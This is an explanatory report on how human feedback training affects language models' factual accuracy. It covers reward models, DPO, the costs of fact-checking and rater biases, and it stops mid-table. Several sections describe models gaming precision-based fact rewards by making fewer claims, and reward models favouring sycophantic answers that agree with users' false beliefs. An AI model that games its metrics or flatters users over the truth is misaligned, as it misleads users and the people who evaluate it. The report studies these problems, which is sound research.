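# Human feedback and factual accuracy in language models: its costs, its biases and its effects

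## How human feedback trains a model, and what factual consistency means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That makes it fluent, but predicting text is a different task from answering a request well, so developers add further training. People called raters compare answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those marks, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to a wide range of written requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

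Comparisons are attractive because judging is easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the method, that most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer even if they couldn't write the clearer one themselves. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check against, as with two poems or two tones of voice. A factual question does have a right answer, but a method built on preferences has no separate way to record it.

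### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and began with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. They first trained it to imitate example answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the starting model for the later steps. Raters then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. Some teams collect finer judgements (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better"), but Lambert notes that they still reduce these to a binary label before training. That label doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the answer, or why.

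The next step fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single score. Raters supply only comparisons, so the fitting needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. The score gap that matches a given split of opinion is the logarithm of the odds. If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If 90% prefer A, it is 2.20.

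The reward model is trained to minimize a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If answer A scores 0.85 higher than answer B, the loss is 0.36 when a rater picks A and 1.20 when a rater picks B. When seven of ten raters pick A and three pick B, this gap gives the lowest total loss, so a reward model that fits well reproduces the raters' split. Adding five points to every score changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and set the average score of the human-written answers to 0.

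The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is a constant β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted on, and because without it the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

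The best possible solution to this penalised problem has a simple form:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.85, the preferred answer ends up about 4,800 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, 2.3 times as likely at β = 1, and only 1.09 times as likely at β = 10. Real training runs approximate this optimum, because computing it exactly requires a sum over every possible answer.

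If the reward model gives a true answer and a false answer the same score, the exponential terms in the formula cancel, and the odds between the two answers stay the same as in the starting model. If the false answer scores higher, training raises its odds relative to the true one, and a smaller β makes the increase larger.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on long factual answers, still sets up reinforcement learning with this constraint. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, removed the penalty when they trained models against automatic fact checks.

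Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through all this. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve the optimum for the reward: r equals β × ln(trained probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is the one nobody can afford to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels, leaving

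P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β ln[trained(A)/start(A)] − β ln[trained(B)/start(B)])

Everything on the right is a probability that the language model supplies, so training can adjust the model directly until its shifts in probability match the raters' choices. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Training needs no separate reward model and no newly generated answers. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the standard reinforcement learning route. However, DPO uses the same preference pairs, so its simpler training adds no information to the raters' labels.

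Both routes seem to work best on on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, this means data from the current version of the model. For preference data the term is looser and covers feedback on outputs from the model in training or a close predecessor. The reasoning is that each model has its own phrasing and typical mistakes, so labels on another model's answers are less useful for training this one. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were of outputs from the supervised starting model, with some from later versions, and developers can repeat the process with new comparisons each time. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", though he points to developers who ran several rounds and found them useful. If this need is real, old labels become less useful as models change, and new ones are expensive.

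### What a preference label leaves out

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The correct year is 1869. One answer gives 1867 in a clear, well-organised paragraph, and another gives 1896 in a muddled one. A rater prefers the clear paragraph. Both answers are false, but they still form a valid preference pair, because the formulas above require only that the label record which answer the rater preferred.

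Lambert makes the same point more generally. The chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison may be incorrect. He adds that models can still learn from such pairs. They can learn to write clearly, or to prefer a nearly correct answer to one that is far off. But this pair cannot teach the year 1869, because neither answer contains it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the problem lies in the training target itself. The reward model trains on human approval, and a language model can exploit any difference between what people approve of and what is good.

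Developers can instruct raters to put truth first, but this competes with other aims. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the training instructions could still mark the less accurate answer as better. Mathematics is an easier case because a developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as better. Most factual prose can't be checked mechanically in this way.

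The effect of raters' mistakes depends heavily on their direction. Random noise is error that can go in either direction, independently from one rater to the next. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the more accurate answer, a majority of 11 raters is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost always right. In the reward model, this noise shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores without reversing it.

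Systematic bias is error that runs consistently in one direction. If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the reward gap converges to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of the false answer. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove the bias.

The standard mathematical description of RLHF, as Casper and colleagues set it out, treats feedback as a person's judgement plus random noise. They think this is too optimistic, because mistakes can be correlated across raters, and on tasks that are hard to evaluate they expect feedback to be "biased in unknown ways". Lambert lists known biases, including a preference for longer answers, too much weight on how an answer begins, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Raters also miss errors.

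Agreement between raters is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people who share a bias also agree. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. That figure doesn't show how often the preferred answer was the accurate one.

### Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination

Whether feedback makes a model more accurate depends on what its answers should agree with. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a source text that the user or developer has given the model, such as an article to summarise. The term "factual consistency" covers both, though an answer can fully meet one standard and fail the other.

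*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, gives the example of a made-up document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If someone asks where the games took place according to the document, the answer "Cape Town" is faithful to the document but false about the world, while "Paris" is the reverse.

The distinction is older than RLHF chatbots. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that compress a BBC article into one sentence. One system gave the year of a London mayoral election as 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. However, over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the article was wrong. That percentage describes those older systems,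 but newer models can still depart from a source or get facts wrong.

"Hallucination" is less clearly defined. In its broad sense it means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Bang and colleagues define it more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it is given. On their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it is consistent with the training data. They distinguish hallucination from factual error because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, which adds nothing to its knowledge.

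A rater can check faithfulness by reading the supplied text closely, but checking factuality means finding a reliable source and sometimes choosing between sources that disagree. Ouyang and colleagues measured the two separately. They counted invented details in tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, and used TruthfulQA, a public question set, to test claims about the world.

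### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer leaves out most of what a checker finds. Claim-level checking splits the answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information, checks each one against evidence, and reports the share supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 such statements and scored 58%, and 40% of their sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements.

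That score depends on some assumptions. Every statement counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The evidence must not contradict itself, and it must be clear whether it supports each statement. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well. Strictly, the score measures agreement with Wikipedia, which is used as a proxy for the truth.

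The larger weakness is that the score measures only precision, the share of stated claims that are correct, and not recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. A biography with 20 claims, 14 of them correct, scores 70%. If it kept only the five safest claims and all five were correct, it would score 100%, although the reader would lose nine true facts. Declining to answer hard prompts can also raise the score, because the average leaves out prompts that the model declined. Min and colleagues acknowledge both loopholes. They also found that errors grow more common towards the end of a biography, so stopping sooner would tend to raise the score.

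A model can learn to exploit the same loophole in training. Wang and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for long answers in which every claim checked out, with a modest deduction for answers with little detail. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, one version of the training raised the share of correct claims from 89.9% to 96.2%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2. That works out to a change from roughly 20 correct claims and 2 wrong ones per answer to about 11 correct and 0.4 wrong. The change probably helps a reader who needs a drug dose, but perhaps not one who wants a survey of a subject.

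A model can also inflate its precision while saying more. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained on precision alone gained 24.7 percentage points in precision and stated more supported facts than before. But its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with those of the model it started from, apparently because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision. Recall needs its own correction. *FactAlign* (2024) uses F1@100 as its main measure, a score that combines precision with recall so that an answer also loses points for what it leaves out.

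## What human feedback costs, and why checking facts costs more

Measures such as precision and F1@100 need a verdict on every claim in an answer. When people supply those verdicts, the work takes far longer than choosing the better of two answers, and in specialist fields it also needs people who charge more. The bill for any kind of human feedback is a product of a few quantities:

cost = N × k × t × w × v ÷ (1 − d)

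N is the number of comparisons the developer trains on, k is the number of raters who judge each one, t is the hours per judgement and w is the hourly pay. To account for vendors and quality control, v is the total the developer spends for every dollar that reaches a rater. Finally, d is the share of collected comparisons that the developer throws away.

Two illustrative cases show how widely the cost can vary, assuming no overhead and no waste (v = 1, d = 0). Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons, and one general rater spends five minutes on each at $20 an hour. That takes about 4,170 hours and costs about $83,000. If three experts instead judge each comparison, spending 30 minutes apiece at $125 an hour, the work takes 75,000 hours and costs about $9.4 million, or 112.5 times as much. Higher pay accounts for a factor of 6.25, longer judgements for a factor of 6 and the extra raters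 for a factor of 3, so time matters about as much as the hourly rate.

Overhead and waste raise both bills by the same proportion. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce and grade training data for AI laboratories, pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to contractors. A customer would then pay about $1.43 to $1.67 per dollar of rater pay, plus the cost of its own staff who write instructions and inspect the results. With v at 1.5 and a fifth of the data discarded, the illustrative bills become about $156,000 and $17.6 million. The discard share is a guess, since developers rarely publish theirs.

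One way to save money is to use fewer raters per comparison. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, so tripling the cost raises accuracy by eight percentage points. The same money could pay for single judgements on three times as many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used one rater per comparison for InstructGPT "for cost reasons", and acknowledged that repeated labels could have helped them find where raters disagreed.

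InstructGPT also shows how a developer can get more pairs from each hour of reading. Its reward model trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, about 26,600 from customers and the rest from contractors. At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, that gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them are worth much less than 36 separate comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass (it learned its training examples too closely to judge new ones well), so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

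The roughly 40 contractors came through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. OpenAI's researchers screened applicants, rewrote confusing instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly so that they could communicate closely with its members. All the time they spent on this counts towards v. The researchers also generally told raters to skip items that required expertise the raters lacked. This keeps both t and w down, but it leaves out some of the questions that would be most expensive to fact-check.

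### How a data contract runs

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how developers buy preference data from vendors as of 2026. Vendors can organise a limited number of raters, and they favour customers who are well known or have large budgets, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

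Next, the developer and the vendor agree on instructions, which are long documents about priorities and corner cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematical reasoning and coding, the developer must reserve raters weeks ahead. If it then decides to wait for a better version of its model, it can't simply postpone the work, because the vendor has planned its workforce around the booking.

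The data arrives in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000. At the rates in the illustrative cases, with v at 1.5, that sum would buy 200,000 general comparisons or about 1,800 expert ones, before any are discarded.

The developer spends the first weeks mainly narrowing down the goals and the method, and can expect to throw out more of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. This requires a working training pipeline from the start, so that the developer can test each batch and tell the vendor what to change. A team new to the process may not have one, and can reach the last weeks still paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used,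 and he regards this as a normal cost of the business.

Spending also continues after a successful contract, because on-policy data goes out of date as the model changes. Suppose raters compare answers from a model that often states wrong dates confidently. After training on those labels, the model hedges its dates but pads its answers with doubtful background. The old pairs contain many examples of the first mistake and few of the second, so a reward model fitted to them would be unreliable on the new answers. The developer therefore samples from the new model and pays raters again. If old labels lost all their value each time, five rounds would cost five times as much as one. They probably keep some value, but nobody has published a good estimate of how fast it fades. Lambert cites the example of Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta, for which the developers gathered preferences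 in 14 stages.

Other kinds of human data stay useful for longer. Example answers that people write for supervised fine-tuning don't depend on what the current model produces, and Lambert notes that buying them is less rushed. A checked fact, such as the Suez Canal's opening in 1869, also remains valid when the model changes, but a new model makes new claims that somebody has to check.

### Why a factual check takes longer

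A rater states a preference by reading two answers and picking one. For claim-level checking, the rater must also search for evidence on every claim in both answers, read enough to reach a verdict on each, and usually record the evidence. This work grows with the number of claims, so long answers cost more to check even when they are easy to read.

False claims can take longer to check than true ones. A rater can stop at the first passage that confirms a claim, but has to keep reading to conclude that no such passage exists. In their work on FActScore, Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that raters had marked as unsupported in biographies from PerplexityAI, an assistant with web search. For seven of them, finding the problem required reading an entire Wikipedia page, often because the page omitted something it would have included if true.

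For FActScore (2023), Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience at $15 to $25 an hour, after a two-hour qualification test, and checking cost $4 per biography. They kept the cost down in several ways. InstructGPT first split each biography into statements, and people corrected the split. Raters checked three biographies of the same person in one sitting, searched only Wikipedia, and worked without a second rater on 90% of the material. Even so, checking the project's other 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000, and Min and colleagues used an automatic checker instead. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) followed much the same procedure at $2 per paragraph, with about 21 statements in each.

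Biographies are close to the easiest text to check, since most of what a rater needs is on one page. Checking only against Wikipedia introduces some error. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 statements about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. Searching that widely every time would catch such cases but would cost more than $4.

More recent projects required more thorough work. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a professional annotation company supplied three native speakers of Japanese, who each judged all 1,952 claims from a set of model answers. For each claim, they read the question, the full answer and up to ten web pages in a fixed order. They then recorded a verdict, the claim's importance, the URL of the evidence and the passage that decided the verdict. The work took 294 hours in total, which excludes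 most of the time that searching would take, because the raters were given a list of pages.

Specialised claims take longer still. For *DeepFact* (2026), outside experts and in-house annotators spent over 400 hours checking 944 claims from 20 long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. The checking consisted of an initial round and three rounds of audit. In the test portion of the data, the initial round covered 621 claims and took 65.5% of the experts' time, while the last audit covered 182 claims and took under 6%. A team that maintains a fixed test set can therefore do most of the checking at the start and use the results for years. A developer training a model benefits less, because each round of training produces answers that nobody has checked.

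At the other extreme, people labelled part of *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set for hallucination, at roughly 350 claims an hour by marking each claim only as "correct" or "incorrect". Labelling the whole set at that speed would still have taken about 100 hours, so the project used language models, which labelled it for about $50.

| Work | What raters did | Human time per claim |
|---|---|---|
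| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | Labelled the statements in one paragraph together | 9–14 seconds |
| *MUCH* | Marked each claim correct or incorrect | About 10 seconds |
| Min and colleagues | Checked statements against Wikipedia | Roughly 17–28 seconds |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | Consulted up to ten supplied pages and quoted evidence | 3 minutes per rater, 9 minutes in total |
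| *DeepFact* | Verified claims from research reports over four rounds | At least 25 minutes in total |

Most of these times come from dividing published totals. The one for Min and colleagues is rougher because it comes from dividing the price by the hourly pay. Still, the longest time is about 150 times the shortest, which is too large a difference for rounding to explain. Ten seconds leaves almost no time to find and read a source, so the fast rates probably hold only when the evidence is already at hand or the claims are simple. The slower rates seem closer to what a developer would face with the mix of questions users actually ask, although no source here measures that directly.

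The slower rates make the first illustrative case much more expensive. Suppose each of the two answers in a comparison makes 35 claims, about as many as a ChatGPT biography in the FActScore work. At three minutes a claim, one rater needs 3.5 hours per comparison instead of five minutes. For 50,000 comparisons at $20 an hour, the cost rises from $83,000 to $3.5 million. At 25 minutes a claim and $125 an hour, it would be about $180 million. A developer could reduce this by checking only a sample of answers, or only the claims that directly answer the question, but raters would still judge the unchecked claims by how they read.

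Checking faithfulness avoids the open-ended search, but raters may still have a lot to read. Raters for *VeriTrail* (2025) earned $15 to $20 an hour comparing claims with a collection of articles. To avoid overloading them, the project showed them only the nine or ten articles associated with each claim.

Marking exactly which words are unsupported is harder than judging an answer as a whole. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) estimates that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an earlier dataset, this way cost roughly $3,000. Two raters, each paid $25 an hour, labelled every answer. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers, but on only 78.8% of the marked passages. A developer who wants to know where an answer goes wrong may therefore need more raters per answer, as well as more of each rater's time.

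### What experts charge

Advertised pay for physicians and lawyers is several times what general raters earn. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI") that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average AI trainer earns $31, according to figures Mercor compiled from job sites. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says its experts average around $125 an hour, the rate used in the expert case above, while the average on its website is $111.

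Individual job adverts fit these ranges. Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offered $130 to $180 an hour to physicians with at least two years of clinical practice in the United States. Its broader *Expert Model Trainer* advert offered $50 to $140 and listed lawyers and doctors among the people the company had worked with. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports a higher rate of up to $250 for a dermatologist, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, gives $400 for a civil rights attorney. Advertised maximums are a poor guide to typical pay, though. An Italian lawyer quoted by Dagens PS said his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour.

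The market for this work has grown quickly. Mercor's annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, four months after reaching $1 billion, and the company says it pays out over $4 million a day. That is roughly $1.5 billion a year, or 73% of gross revenue, a little above Sacra's range. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that gross annualised revenue from AI training at Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

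Foody also says that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a shortage would fit with the high pay. These totals cover far more than the preference pairs used in RLHF, since the same contractors also write difficult problems, example answers and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer).

Rubrics are expensive to write for each prompt, but a finished rubric can grade any number of answers from any model, so it should go stale more slowly than a preference pair. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They made up requests a user might send, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed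 the result. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Stopping a project early wastes some of the money spent on recruiting and instructing people.

Developers can also save money by allowing less time per task, because halving t in the formula halves the bill. A contractor told Bianet, for *Humans in the machine*, that the client on her project sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A rater who must stop after a few minutes can still say which answer reads better, but may not have finished searching for evidence.

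Paying raters per item creates a similar pressure, and Casper and colleagues warn that it encourages them to cut corners. Raters for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* earned $2 per paragraph, and each paragraph took three to five minutes. They made the equivalent of $40 an hour if they finished in three minutes and $24 if they took five. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but the buyer then has to check that people are working. Mercor requires time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

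### Computing costs and undisclosed figures

Rater pay and computing are separate expenses. Spending on raters rises with the number and difficulty of the judgements, while spending on computing rises with the size of the model and the length of training. The reward model connects the two, because once the developer has paid for enough comparisons to fit it, it can score new answers without further human work. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. DPO saves computing but does not reduce spending on raters.

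The final reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day. As a rough illustration, a modern chip that sustains 0.4 petaflop/s and rents for $3 an hour could complete the InstructGPT run for about $11,000. That is well below the $83,000 for raters in the cheaper illustrative case, but it leaves out failed and experimental runs, and newer models may use far more computing at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues reported that data and computing together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they didn't say how much of that went to raters.

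Laboratories have since published little that would settle the matter. Lambert calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it. This is partly because vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. The buyer's identity can also be kept secret, and managers on Katya's project referred to the buyer only as "the client". In 2023, Casper and colleagues proposed disclosure standards for companies that use RLHF. Outsiders can find the hourly pay in a job advert, but they still have to guess how many judgements a laboratory bought, how long raters spent on each, and how many it threw away.

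## Why raters miss factual errors

A rater with a few minutes for each comparison can't look up every claim but still has to choose an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that such raters judge by what they notice on a first reading, such as fluency and complex wording, and give less weight to anything that takes work to check. Confidence, length and agreement with the rater's own beliefs are also usually easier to notice than whether a claim is true.

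How much harm a shortcut does depends on the cue. Suppose a rater properly checks the facts in a share c of comparisons and gets all of those right. In the rest, the rater follows a cue that points to the more accurate answer with probability q. Then

P(rater picks the more accurate answer) = c + (1 − c) × q

Raters who never check facts could still pick the accurate answer in, say, 70% of comparisons. If that rate falls to 40% because false answers tend to sound more confident, a rater must check more than one comparison in six to do better than a coin toss, assuming that checking always identifies the accurate answer. Raters who check less than that have a systematic bias toward the false answer, which a majority vote won't remove.

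### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues first tested how much each kind of error affects an overall rating. They collected 900 texts: answers from four language models, plus human-written references. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and "how to" guides. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor fluency
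- going beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong formatting
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request (a failure of faithfulness)
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

A regression then estimated how far the overall rating fell when each type of error was present. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four types had no effect, but they occurred in under 1% of texts, too few to conclude that raters don't mind them.

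Factual errors may have had little weight in the quality ratings because raters did not notice them, or because raters noticed them and did not care much. The workers who marked errors also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on AC1, a measure of inter-rater agreement that corrects for chance. Noise in a label shrinks its weight in a regression, so part of the difference in weight may come from less reliable labels for factual errors.

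Raters also had trouble judging factuality separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although showing an answer under the wrong prompt doesn't make its claims less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression, which then affects how they judge each type of error.

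For their second experiment, they generated 1,500 new answers and varied the tone with instructions that raters never saw. Some told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, and others told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. (Another pair of instructions varied how complex the language was.) A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer really contains, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. Leaving out refusals, they and the crowd workers reported these rates of factual error:

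| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Their ranking of all three tones by number of errors was the reverse of the researchers'. Suppose someone draws one authoritative and one cautious answer at random, and only one contains a factual error. By the researchers' figures, the authoritative answer is the faulty one about 70% of the time. A rater who always trusted the more confident answer would then have a q of about 0.3. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

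These rates come from a small sample. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly over the five versions of the instructions, each rate rests on about 60 answers and no more than 15 errors. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers served as the experts themselves and knew which effect they were looking for. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

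The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay left them little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven types of error. The professional raters for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* spent about three minutes on a single claim.

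Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings (0.68). Hosking and colleagues can't say which causes which, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. They also compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, with a Cohere model trained on preference scores without on-policy reinforcement learning. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more confident. Wen and colleagues later tested this more directly.

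### Long answers

Raters in the same experiments preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Length was also a dominant stylistic influence on votes in large public comparisons of chatbots, and correcting for it substantially changed the ranking of models, according to an analysis cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

A preference for longer answers is harder to call a bias than a preference for confident ones, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Researchers tried to remove the influence of length by balancing the training data by length, in a study that *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites. The resulting reward models predicted preferences less accurately overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

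*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether people just pick the longer text. It used answers generated at three intended levels of quality, and the better ones were nearly always longer. Always choosing the longer answer would have identified the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, but human raters chose the better one in only 66.9%, so they were clearly also using other cues. The project also had models rewrite the answers so that the weaker ones were longer. This couldn't isolate length bias, because rewriting a text to a new length can also change its quality.

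Errors are also easier to miss in long answers, because a rater with a fixed amount of time can check a smaller share of the claims.

### Answers that agree with the user

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. One explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A regression on those labels correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

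With other features held equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. They were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Both effects were small, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Agreeing with the user conflicts with being accurate when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and grouped them into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued persuasively for the false belief. To make the sycophantic answers especially strong, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the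 one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Part of the model's training data came from AI feedback, so human raters may not be responsible for the whole pattern. But the bare correction probably scored lower mainly because it was short and gave no reasons, which would fit with raters rewarding what they can see.

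Sharma and colleagues also showed each pair of answers, one sycophantic and one an explained correction, to five crowd workers without internet access. The workers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. They had not stated the false belief themselves, so they had no need to defend it. Lambert describes a proposal to avoid sycophancy by having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. That might remove the pleasure of being agreed with, but the crowd workers' mistakes suggest that raters would still sometimes choose persuasive false answers. Dividing the work would also make longer conversations impractical to rate, because the person writing the next message would have to wait for the rater's choice.

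A 2026 re-examination, *From Preference Data to Personalization* by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, found a weaker preference for agreement. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user is often correct, so agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy. They had a model grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. In a validation test, the grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of items. They then applied the grader to three sets of human preferences, including the Anthropic one.

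| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

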